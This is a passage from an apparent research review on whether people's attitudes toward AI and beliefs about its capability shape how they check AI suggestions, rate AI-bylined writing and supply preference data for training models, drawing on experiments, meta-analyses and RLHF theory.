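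Accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare, since a rater who approved everything without looking would be 90% accurate in the last row of the table. Comparing the harm done by each kind of mistake is more informative. In 1,000 items containing 100 errors, the sceptics catch 70 errors and raise 270 false alarms, while the enthusiasts catch 55 and raise 162. The sceptics' 15 extra catches therefore come with 108 extra false alarms, about seven for each. If a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm, the project should prefer the sceptics despite their lower accuracy. That probably isn't the case for tags on holiday photographs, but it might well be in a pharmacy, where, as *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* notes, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption but a miss could mean a dispensing error.

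### The emissions results again

Applying the same formulas to the percentages implied by Beck's regression gives a d' of about 0.80 and a c of -0.08 for the half less favourable to AI, and a d' of about 0.68 and a c of 0.06 for the more favourable half. So sceptics seem to have flagged figures more readily and to have been slightly better at telling right figures from wrong ones.

The evidence that sceptics flag more readily is more convincing than the evidence that they are better at spotting errors. The gap in d' is small, and the uneven difficulty of the items could produce part of it. Nearly four fifths of participants wrongly rejected the BlackBerry figure, and few can have rejected the other two correct figures, or the average false-alarm rate would be much higher. A general readiness to flag would have little effect on items that almost everyone or almost no one flags. It would therefore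 raise the hit rate more than the false-alarm rate, making sceptics appear more discerning than they were. Analysing each table separately could show whether this happened.

The sceptics' lead in accuracy also depends on the experiment's high error rate. Given the flagging rates in Beck's regression, the two halves would be equally accurate if about 27% of the figures were wrong. If 10% were wrong, the half more favourable to AI would be more accurate, by 65% to 63%. This assumes that people would flag at the same rates if errors were rarer, which might not hold over a long job. In the experiment, though, starting with three correct suggestions didn't make people flag noticeably less afterwards.

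The researchers controlled the typing condition, unlike people's attitudes toward AI. Asking people to type a correction reduced both hits and false alarms, as a higher cut-off for flagging errors would. The increase in missed errors resembles the one seen among people who like AI, but a project can quickly remove the typing effect. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct whatever the first group flags.

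### Other studies that measured attitudes

Nobody appears to have repeated the emissions experiment. The nearest parallel is *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), in which 295 people saw 80 faces, half real and half synthetic. Each face came with a prediction, which supposedly came from an AI for one group and from other people for the other. Half the predictions were wrong. The AI group agreed with 76% of the right predictions and 45% of the wrong ones. The two groups were about equally accurate (66% with AI predictions and 67% with human ones), and neither followed its predictions significantly more than the other.

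In the face study, d' measures how well people tell real faces from synthetic ones, and the criterion measures their leaning toward one answer or the other. Among people who were given AI predictions, those with more positive attitudes toward AI had a lower d', but attitudes had no effect on the criterion. This need not contradict the suggestion that attitudes mainly affect readiness to flag errors, because the two studies measure different things. The predictions were wrong equally often for real and synthetic faces, so someone who copied every prediction would score zero on both measures. Greater reliance on the AI would therefore lower d', even for someone who could tell the faces apart as well as anyone else without it.

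In both the face study and the emissions study, people who liked AI made more mistakes when its advice was often wrong. The face study doesn't establish that they were worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. Its participants also filled in the attitude questionnaire after seeing the faces, so 80 predictions of very mixed quality may have influenced their answers.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* provides weaker support. Its participants classified samples with help from a biased AI. In the second experiment, people who accepted more of the bad advice also tended to trust AI in healthcare more. The correlation was 0.35, so each measure accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Trust in medical AI is narrower than a general liking for AI, and people who found the advice helpful may have become more trusting as a result.

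Some studies found no effect. In studies cited in *Adjust for Trust*, for example, people's general propensity to trust did not predict reliance. This may be because a questionnaire about AI predicts what people do with AI better than one about trust in general. Testing this would require giving the same people both questionnaires.

Raters may also reject AI suggestions because they overrate their own judgment, even if they have nothing against AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions less weight than they deserved, mainly because they were overconfident and to a lesser extent because they doubted the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

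### What AI suggestions do to most people

Unlike Beck's experiment, several others compare people who see AI suggestions with people who don't. They show how strongly suggestions affect people in general, which gives some idea of how much further effect attitudes could have.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), the same participants labelled medical images with and without an AI's help. Measured against the dataset's original labels, AI help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. When the researchers instead used an independent radiologist's labels and kept only the 27 unambiguous cases, it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, about half the original gain. An audit of raters' attitudes would face the same risk. If the answer key contains some of the AI's own mistakes, raters who correctly overrule the AI are marked wrong, and this lowers sceptics' scores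 the most because they overrule it more often.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected 7,000 annotations from 350 people on subjective tasks with several plausible answers. Suggestions from a language model made people more confident but not faster. People adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. Language models then scored higher when evaluated against those labels than against labels from unaided people. The experiment varied the suggestions, not the annotators' attitudes, but it shows why agreement between a model and its reviewers is weak evidence that the model is right.

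The effect can be larger when the suggestions are biased. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races with help from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, people chose candidates from each group equally often. When the AI favoured one group, people also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. The figure of about 90% comes from the condition with severe bias, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

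The attitudes Wilson and colleagues measured were participants' unconscious associations between race and status, not attitudes toward AI. In some circumstances, participants followed the bias in the recommendations even when they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant. Such a low opinion of a particular system is closer to a belief about its capability than to a general attitude toward AI.

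### Teachers who disapproved of AI and deferred to it

In all these experiments, a suggestion from a colleague might have swayed people just as much. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers marked as correct or incorrect, along with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong, either too harsh because the work deserved 8 or too lenient because it deserved 2. The researchers attributed it at random to either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then graded the work, and the researchers measured how far that grade was from the one the work deserved.

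Teachers deferred more to a harsh proposed grade when they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Their final grades were an average of 1.59 points from the fair grade when they thought an AI had proposed it, compared with 1.39 points for a colleague. The study's regression estimate of the difference is somewhat larger, at 0.30 points, and is the source of its headline figure of 22%. When the proposed grade was lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

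This experiment tested the effect of labels in an error-checking task, not whether attitudes made that effect larger or smaller. The researchers asked about attitudes afterwards. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching module on the study, reports that the teachers averaged -1.03 on a scale from -5 to +5 for willingness to let AI grade, and -1.33 for whether doing so was ethically acceptable. They also rated the AI as less able than a human colleague. Dolan (2026) reported the result under the headline *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

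That headline is accurate about the teachers as a group, but it doesn't contradict the emissions study. A group can disapprove of AI and defer to it on average while its most disapproving members defer the least. Goulas and colleagues didn't report testing whether this was true of the teachers. They did find that deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology. Those teachers may well like AI more than their colleagues do, which would fit Beck's result, but people can be confident with technology and still strongly dislike AI, as many programmers do.

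The label changed how teachers responded to grades that were too harsh, but not to grades that were too lenient. A single number for how readily a rater accepts errors would not capture this difference. If attitudes toward AI work in a similar way, they might have a substantial effect on how raters check a batch of harsh errors and none on how they check a batch of mostly lenient ones.

Making raters more sceptical may not make them better at checking AI output. In a trial described in the same teaching module, Puppart and Aru tested something close to this by giving students a short lesson in AI literacy. The lesson didn't significantly reduce the students' over-reliance on wrong advice, but it made them ignore right advice more often.

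## How attitudes change ratings when people are told that AI made something

In the Greek experiment, the researchers could compare each teacher's grade with the grade the work deserved. Poems and messages of sympathy have no correct grade, so to test whether mentioning AI changes their ratings, researchers show everyone the same text and vary only what they say about its author. On average, people rate a text slightly lower when they think AI wrote it. A few of these experiments also measured participants' attitudes toward AI, and some found a larger drop among people who dislike it.

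### Same text, different byline

Researchers usually assign bylines to raters at random, so the groups should start out with similar attitudes toward AI. Comparing real human writing with real AI writing can't isolate the byline's effect, because the texts differ too.

Some experiments vary both the text and the byline. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took 65 patients' questions from an online forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from a chatbot. Each participant read one question and one reply, and was told, truthfully or not, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. Their average ratings of the replies' empathy, on a 5-point scale, were:

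| | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Reply written by a chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Reply written by a physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The physician byline raised ratings of the chatbot's replies by 0.35 points and ratings of the physicians' replies by 0.25. The chatbot's replies scored about a point higher than the physicians' under either byline, so the wording mattered about three times as much as the byline.

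A byline can affect only people who notice it, so researchers often exclude participants who can't name the stated author afterwards. This can undo the random assignment. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept the 1,454 who passed three checks, one of which was naming the stated author. Of those, 978 had been told "physician" and only 476 "chatbot". If the two groups started out equal in size, about 79% of the physician group passed, compared with 38% of the chatbot group. Perhaps many people overlooked the label and assumed that a doctor had replied because the forum was called AskDocs. The people who remained in the two groups may no longer be alike, including in how they feel about AI.

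### The average penalty

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis, gives the broadest estimate. It pools 440 effects from earlier studies, covering 76,142 people, and finds that people respond less favourably to AI than to humans, with an average Cohen's d of -0.21. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual responses vary. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be more favourable than one responding to a human about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

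Results vary widely around that average. The 95% prediction interval, the range likely to contain the true effect in a new setting, runs from -1.20 to 0.78. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so if they follow a bell curve, about a third of them would favour AI.

The average penalty has also shrunk, from -0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to -0.12 in studies since 2020. The recent studies show no penalty in judgments of performance or competence (0.02), but still show one in emotional responses (-0.17). Labels may therefore affect ratings of an answer's accuracy less than ratings of how much people like it.

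The penalty was twice as large when the same people responded to both AI and a human (-0.38) as when separate groups did (-0.19). It was -0.27 when the human was an expert but almost zero when the human was not. An AI label might therefore lower an answer's rating more if raters see it next to an answer labelled as a doctor's. However, these comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways, and about 30% of the effects concern what people did or chose, not how they judged or felt about something.

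The synthesis of 163 studies described earlier, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), explains some of this variation by perceived capability and the need for personal treatment. In a version of the analysis that splits the decisions at the median on both, the average effects were as follows, with positive numbers meaning a preference for AI:

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
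|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | -0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | -0.70 | -0.40 |

Even in the one group favourable to AI, the 80% prediction interval runs from -0.26 to 0.66, so a new study could easily find a preference for humans.

The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. *Not all AI is created equal* finds the most negative responses to robots (-0.83), whereas MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that people in the other meta-analysis were more favourable to physical robots than to intangible algorithms. The -0.83 comes from only 13 effects, so the choice of studies could explain much of the conflict.

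### A penalty that was hard to remove

Both meta-analyses cover much more than ratings of text. The largest body of evidence on creative writing comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), which reports 16 experiments run between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 participants. In most of them, people read a poem or story written by ChatGPT and were told that its author was either an AI or a participant in an earlier study. Evaluations fell by an average of 6.2% when people thought AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), which reported the team's first results, found no meaningful effect for short stories, and a few of the later experiments also found none on some measures.

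Raj and colleagues spent much of the project trying to remove the penalty by varying the narrator, the characters and the description of the AI, but nothing reliably worked. In one attempt, they asked some of 3,590 people to judge a piece's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence, as a rating project might. The penalty was about the same in both groups. Telling raters to be objective may therefore not be enough if they can see who or what wrote the text.

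Poor writing by ChatGPT can't explain the penalty either, because the penalty also appeared in the last experiment, where 1,572 people read prize-winning stories from a magazine's competitions. People rated the stories 0.39 points less appealing when the byline named an AI, and the drop was the same when it named a person working with an AI. In the experiments that measured whether people felt the writing was inauthentic, that feeling statistically accounted for the penalty. But in the one experiment where people could give up ten cents of their bonus to read another piece, the label had no detectable effect on their choice.

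Labels also affect judgments of factual writing. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed an article about universal basic income to a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Labeling the article as generated by ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a 5-point scale. The label also made people less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI.

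Another experiment found no significant effect on persuasion, although nearly everyone believed the labels. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages shifted people's views by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labelled as AI-written were about 1 point less persuasive than the same messages labelled as human-written, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. People may trust a text less because of its label and still be persuaded by its argument.

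### Why an average penalty is not an effect of attitude

It is tempting to read a penalty for AI labels as proof that raters' dislike of AI is distorting their ratings. But a fixed-content experiment compares labels, not people. In the model of a rating introduced earlier, the label is a feature, and an attitude effect specific to the label is g. The label may also lower the ratings of someone whose attitude is neutral. If h is that shared shift, then

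label effect for one rater = h + g × attitude

and the average label effect = h + g × (average attitude).

Suppose that a pool contains equal numbers of enthusiasts, with an attitude of +1, and sceptics, with an attitude of -1. Their average attitude is zero, so the average label effect is simply h and contains no information about g:

| | h | g | Effect on enthusiasts | Effect on sceptics | Average effect |
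|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone marks AI down | -0.3 | 0 | -0.3 | -0.3 | -0.3 |
| Only sceptics mark AI down | -0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | -0.6 | -0.3 |
| The groups react in opposite ways | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 | -0.3 | 0 |

Attitude matters equally in the second and third pools and plays no part in the first. Yet the first two pools would both show an overall AI penalty, while the third would show no overall effect from the labels.

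The published averages leave all these possibilities open. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* tested whether the results depended on factors such as study design, the share of women in the sample and a country's unemployment rate, but not on participants' attitudes toward AI. Raj and colleagues found no consistent differences in the penalty by familiarity with AI tools. In another experiment, they had some people read an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities before rating a story, and this didn't change the penalty either. Familiarity with AI and beliefs about its abilities are not attitudes, but these results count against the idea that the penalty comes mainly from ignorance of what AI can do.

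To estimate g, researchers have to let the effect of attitude differ between the labels. Adding attitude to the analysis as a control variable doesn't do this. Festor and colleagues added it as a control in their experiments on relationship advice and reported that their main results were unaffected, as one would expect in a randomised experiment. If the labelled groups have similar attitudes, b raises or lowers the ratings in each group by about the same amount, so removing it hardly changes the gap between them.

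### Two slopes for the same stories

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write two stories of about 200 words and showed each participant one of them. One group saw the story credited to "J. Taylor", described as an American fiction writer, another saw it credited to Claude, and a third saw no byline. Participants rated the story from 1 to 7 on creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend it.

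Todasco and Cesare found that the labels had no reliable effect on any of the four ratings. Averaged across the four, stories credited to J. Taylor scored 4.72, those credited to Claude 4.52, and unlabelled ones 4.37. The gap between the two bylines is about 4%, not far from the 6.2% in the much larger project by Raj and colleagues. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that, with 254 participants in three groups, they could easily have missed a penalty of that size. Participants did notice the bylines, estimating that J. Taylor had spent about two and a half hours on the story and Claude about six minutes.

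Attitudes mattered more for recommendations. Participants had rated their general positivity toward AI on a 5-point scale. Each additional standard deviation of positivity was associated with a recommendation 1.17 points higher when a story was credited to Claude and 0.39 points higher when it was credited to J. Taylor.

The larger slope might look like the effect of attitude on ratings of AI work. But people who liked AI also gave higher recommendations when they thought a human had written the story. Perhaps they are more generous raters, or perhaps they enjoy light summer fiction. Whatever the reason, there is no cause to think that it stops operating when the byline changes. In the terms of the model, the slope for J. Taylor's stories is b, the slope for Claude's is b + g, and subtracting one from the other leaves

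g = 1.17 - 0.39 = 0.78.

About a third of the larger slope therefore has nothing to do with the AI label. The slopes and the average recommendations for each byline give a rough picture of how different people would respond:

| Attitude toward AI | Credited to Claude | Credited to J. Taylor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 2.81 | 3.92 | -1.11 |
| Average | 3.98 | 4.31 | -0.33 |
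| One standard deviation above average | 5.15 | 4.70 | +0.45 |

This calculation assumes that the groups had the same average attitude and that the relationship is a straight line. It shows that the average gap can be modest even when the gap among sceptics is large. The small advantage for Claude among enthusiasts could easily be noise, and Todasco and Cesare conclude only that the penalty disappears when attitudes are very positive.

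The 0.78 is uncertain. The paper's interaction test is significant (p = 0.006), but it covers all three groups at once, not just the difference between the two bylines. Given the group sizes and the spread of ratings, the standard error of that difference is probably about 0.25, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3. The study measured attitude with a single question, which is a noisy measure and would usually make slopes look flatter than they are.

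Another concern is that Todasco and Cesare excluded 46 of their 300 participants, 43 of them for failing to recall the byline. Among people who saw one of the two stories credited to J. Taylor, 27% failed, compared with 12% elsewhere. If some of them forgot the name because the story sounded like a chatbot, the exclusions removed people with a particular experience of AI from one side of the comparison.

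The result also applies only to recommendations. Someone who thinks a story is well written may still not want to recommend AI-written fiction to friends, and that may be a legitimate preference.

### Sympathy and medical advice

Rubin and colleagues found that people see less empathy in replies labelled as AI-written. In a 2024 experiment by Yin and colleagues, people described a difficult situation and judged whether the reply made them feel heard. They rated AI-written replies higher when they believed a human had written them. The researchers also asked about openness to AI, and USC Today quotes one of them, Wakslak, as saying that people who feel more positively toward AI "don't exhibit the response penalty as much". This is the same pattern as in the fiction experiment, though openness to AI affected only some of the results.

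Festor and colleagues found a much smaller penalty. In their first experiment, none of the label effects met their threshold for significance. In the second, they repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a robot or a person. Advice labelled as AI-written then scored lower on overall quality (3.60 against 3.91 on a 5-point scale) and on emotional empathy (3.08 against 3.41), but not significantly lower on the other two kinds of empathy. These effects may have appeared because the label was more prominent. In the first experiment, nearly a third of participants (288 of 931) couldn't correctly recall their instructions, which would have limited the label's effect on their ratings.

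They found that people who liked AI gave higher ratings, which is evidence about b and not about g. The actual author again affected ratings more than the label did. GPT-4's advice scored about half a point higher than the human advice for overall quality.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical answers to patients' medical questions. People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathic, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, when told that an AI had written them, and the drop was no smaller when they were told that a physician had worked with the AI. But they found the answers equally easy to understand under every label, so the AI label didn't simply make them harsher about everything. In the second study, people also said they were less willing to follow the advice if AI was involved,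 yet about as many of them saved a link to the supposed AI service (18.5%) as to the supposed human one (19.3%).

Reis and colleagues asked participants about their attitudes toward AI at the end of each study. Among people who saw the AI label, those who thought AI offered healthcare more opportunities than risks, or expected it to have a greater impact, gave higher ratings. The researchers present this as a sign that their rating scales worked. It isn't evidence of a label-specific effect, because there is no comparison figure like the 0.39 that can be subtracted from Todasco and Cesare's slope of 1.17. Comprehensibility ratings also rose with these attitudes, even though the label itself didn't affect those ratings. This could be because people who like AI are somewhat more generous in all their ratings.

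*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* had people discuss a health conspiracy theory with a language model that was labelled as either an AI or a human. People who saw the AI label rated the model as less neutral than those who saw the human label did, by about half a standard deviation. Within the AI-label group, however, people who thought of machines as objective rated the model as more neutral, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. Taken alone, that correlation could mislead readers into concluding that the AI label made the model seem more impartial.

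*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* includes work on moral questions, such as Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Whether a machine should make a moral decision is a different question from whether moral advice is good. A rater might object strongly to an AI judge and still evaluate an AI's advice on a family quarrel fairly.

### Bad arguments and false claims

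In most of these experiments, nobody can say which rating is right. Two others used material with known flaws, so researchers could check whether a label causes people to make mistakes.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Every participant saw one kind of label throughout, or none. On a 5-point scale, the fallacious comments received these average ratings:

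| Stated author | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

People rated bad arguments about as harshly without a label as with an "AI" label, but more leniently with a "human" label. This suggests that the 0.8-point gap between the two labels came from leniency toward humans rather than bias against AI. An experiment without unlabelled comments might have reported the gap as a bias against AI. People also spent about three minutes less on the task when told that the comments came from a human, with or without AI assistance. The labels made no difference to ratings of sound comments.

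Nahar and colleagues asked participants about their expertise in AI, and controlling for it didn't change the conclusions. Expertise is different from attitude, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who dislike AI are especially lenient toward bad arguments attributed to humans. If they are, an auditor who checked only for harshness toward AI would miss it.

An experiment in China in 2024 also measured attitudes. Its 433 participants rated the credibility of eight health posts in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all of them, four accurate and four based on known rumours. A random selection carried a red notice saying that the text had been detected as AI-generated. The notice made the ratings less accurate. It lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale and, surprisingly, raised the credibility of the false ones.

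The researchers suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable. A simpler explanation may be that the notice just made people less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people in a pilot test found credible and false posts that they found hard to believe, so less certainty would pull both sets of ratings toward the middle of the scale and produce the same pattern.

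Participants then answered eight questions about their negative views of AI. The penalty for accurate posts grew by about 0.2 points with each additional point of dislike on the 5-point attitude scale, both for food safety and for heart and eye disease. The more people disliked AI, the less the notice misled them about false posts on food (coefficient -0.52), but their attitude made no detectable difference for false posts on disease (-0.05).

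Dislike of AI therefore affected how well people judged labelled posts differently for food and disease. On food, the extra doubt among people who disliked AI was greater for false posts than for true ones, which would help them tell the two apart. On disease, their extra doubt was mainly about the true posts, which could only make their judgements less accurate. With two posts of each kind per topic, the difference may come from the particular posts rather than the topic. The attitude questions also came last, as in the face study, so the posts may have influenced people's answers.

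## What is known about attitudes and beliefs in preference data

Raters who supply preference data usually choose between two answers that they know come from AI, unlike participants in the labelling experiments. A general liking for AI applies equally to both answers, so an attitude can affect the choice only if it favours one answer over the other, perhaps because one is bolder or talks about AI. An experiment with simulated driving suggests that beliefs about what an AI can do may affect choices in this way. It is not yet known whether general attitudes do the same in preference data.

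### Judging an AI by what it will do next

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences depend on what raters believe about the system in training, as well as on what they are shown. In their example, a rater compares two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along the edge of a cliff and the other on a longer road well away from it. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the short road, but one who thinks it sometimes swerves should prefer the long road, because a car that learns to imitate the first clip may go over the edge.

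Earlier models of preference left these beliefs out. One assumes that raters add up the rewards visible in each clip. Another assumes that they judge each action by how well it would turn out if the system acted perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect system with the one the rater imagines. Their belief-based preference model is the Bradley-Terry formula with a different score:

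P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1/(1+exp(-α(S_1 - S_2)))

S is the sum of the "advantages" of the actions in a clip. An action's advantage is how much better the rater expects it to turn out than the imagined system's usual behaviour in that situation. Later actions count for less, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) per step. The number α describes how reliably the rater picks the clip with the higher score.

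In a simplified case, a safe action ends a game with 0 points, while a risky one leads to a position from which the system either wins or loses 1 point. A rater who expects the system to win 80% of the time values the risky action at 0.6 and so prefers it. If the trained system wins only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth -0.2, and the rater's preference has taught the system to choose an action that loses points on average. A rater who underestimated a capable system could instead teach it to avoid risks that are worth taking.

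In this theory, the ideal belief is whichever one leads to the best system that training on those clips can produce, and it may be an inaccurate view of what the system can do today. If preferences were unlimited and error-free and the system could learn anything, raters should judge it as though it were already perfect, however poorly it performs now.

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a mistaken belief can cost:

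J ≥ J* - δ/(1-γ)

J* is the expected return, or average total reward, of the system trained with ideal beliefs, and J is the return of the system trained on the actual rater's choices. The error δ is how far the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation. This error can make the worse of two actions look better only if their true values differ by at most δ, so the system loses at most δ each time the situation occurs. In the worst case it occurs at every step, and the losses add up to δ + γδ + γ²δ + ..., which equals δ/(1-γ). An error of 1 point can therefore reduce the return by up to 10 points if γ is 0.9, and by up to 100 if γ is 0.99. The actual loss may be much smaller, and it is zero if the error doesn't change any choice.

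The proof assumes that each clip shows a single step, that raters always choose the clip they score higher, that the system learns each situation separately, and that it ends up satisfying every preference. A chatbot's training meets none of these conditions. Dandekar and colleagues extend the limit to several errors by using the largest δ, but it seems the limit should be twice as large, because a rater who overrates one option by δ and underrates its rival by δ can reverse a true gap of almost 2δ.

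They then simulated a system that can't become perfect, because it moves at random a fixed share of the time. It crosses a 7-by-7 grid, losing 1 point per step, gaining 200 at the goal and losing 200 if it steps on either of two cliff squares. Simulated raters compared routes while assuming some rate of random moves, which might be wrong. After training, the average returns were:

| Random moves the raters assumed | None in reality | 10% in reality | 30% in reality | 50% in reality |
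|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | -4.07 | -8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | -4.92 | -10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | -0.88 | -3.70 | -8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | -0.32 | -4.14 | -7.36 |

Accurate beliefs seem to help on the whole, since they gave the best result in three of the four columns of the table. The exception was the system with 10% random moves, which did better when raters assumed that it made none. Larger errors in raters' beliefs didn't always lead to worse results. The system that made no random moves scored higher when raters assumed 50% than when they assumed 30%. Overconfident raters harmed the systems that made more random moves by teaching them to walk beside the cliffs.

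### Raters who had seen the car crash

To test whether real people's beliefs affect their preferences, Dandekar and colleagues recruited people on Prolific to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third saw no introductory video.

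Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, knowing their choices were meant to improve the car. All the clips showed legal driving, and both clips in a pair followed the same route for the same length of time. In one clip the car drove faster, for example by overtaking a slow vehicle, and in the other it drove more cautiously and stayed behind.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen competent driving did (p = 0.015, after correcting for multiple comparisons). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. With no ties, the chances would be about 66% and 34%.

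Neither the people who saw the crash nor those who saw competent driving differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 and p = 0.847, respectively). The experiment therefore can't show whether the crash made people warier, the competent driving made them bolder, or both. With 46 people per group, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

The researchers also excluded 113 of the 259 participants for failing checks, then dropped another eight at random to make the groups equal. To pass, people had to strongly prefer the good driving in two obvious comparisons and say they were extremely confident. The main analysis then used only answers given with extreme confidence, whereas an ordinary rating project would keep many of the hesitant ones. Confidence may also depend on which video people saw. If the crash left some people unsure about bold driving, removing their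 unsure answers would partly undo the random assignment.

This experiment was designed to change participants' beliefs about the car's capabilities, not their general attitude toward AI. Their written comments suggest that it did, since GPT-4 generally scored comments about the car's skills lower after the crash video. But watching a crash may also change how people feel. The crash group had the most participants who were unwilling to ride in a self-driving car. The video may have put them off, or the groups may have differed from the start.

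Choosing caution after watching this car crash is also reasonable, and would distort the training data only if the video gave a false impression of what the trained car would do.

It isn't clear how far the result applies to chatbots. A rater watching a driving clip wonders what happens next, whereas a written answer is usually complete. The closest parallel may be an AI agent that can either delete some old files or ask permission first. A rater who doubts the agent's competence might prefer that it ask, even if it would have deleted the right files. This is conjecture, since the participants rated only driving.

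### What preference datasets record about raters

Testing whether attitudes affect real preference data requires a dataset that records both raters' attitudes and their ratings. Most public datasets contain little information about raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, describes PRISM, which contains much more. In late 2023, 1,500 people completed a survey, and 1,396 of them then talked with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

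In the survey, 10% of participants said they were not at all familiar with language models, 61% somewhat familiar and 28% very familiar. The 84% who had used one, either directly or inside another product, reported how often and for what. Across all participants, 7% used one every day. The survey also collected demographics, a short description of each person's values, the instructions they would give an AI, and how important they considered qualities such as factuality and safety. It had no scale for general liking or disliking of AI.

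Familiarity is a poor substitute, since Dana, the former translator, would probably call herself very familiar with language models despite disliking AI.

The closest analysis of these answers is *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which examined 29,347 ratings from PRISM to see whether people reward the qualities they say matter to them. The match between stated priorities and ratings didn't differ detectably with familiarity or frequency of use. This doesn't show whether frequent users give higher scores or prefer a different kind of response.

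In another test, closer to that question, Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model with almost no personal information was right 65.8% of the time, and adding demographics and experience with language models lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. So experience didn't help prediction much, at least when combined with demographics in this way. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and also reports values close to zero for familiarity and frequency of use in PRISM.

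The *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) includes a more detailed questionnaire. Its 100 participants rated the harmfulness of 150 requests that someone might send to an AI, and answered eight questions on AI literacy. The analysis combined these answers with measures of empathy, imagination and moral concern, so it can't show the effect of AI literacy by itself. Participants also rated only the requests, not an AI's answers to them.

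A search found no published analyses linking raters' general attitudes toward AI to their ratings in a preference dataset. The search may have missed some, and companies may have unpublished results.

Such a study could use existing methods. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes a week before their error-checking task, and researchers have long compared other attitudes with ratings. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) describes work by Sap and colleagues that related seven attitudes, including traditionalism and support for offensive speech, to people's ratings of how toxic social media posts were. Researchers could also return to earlier raters, as 530 of PRISM's participants came back for *PRISM-X* (2026). They could ask participants like these about AI now, although their attitudes may have changed since they gave the original ratings.

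### How unstable preference labels are

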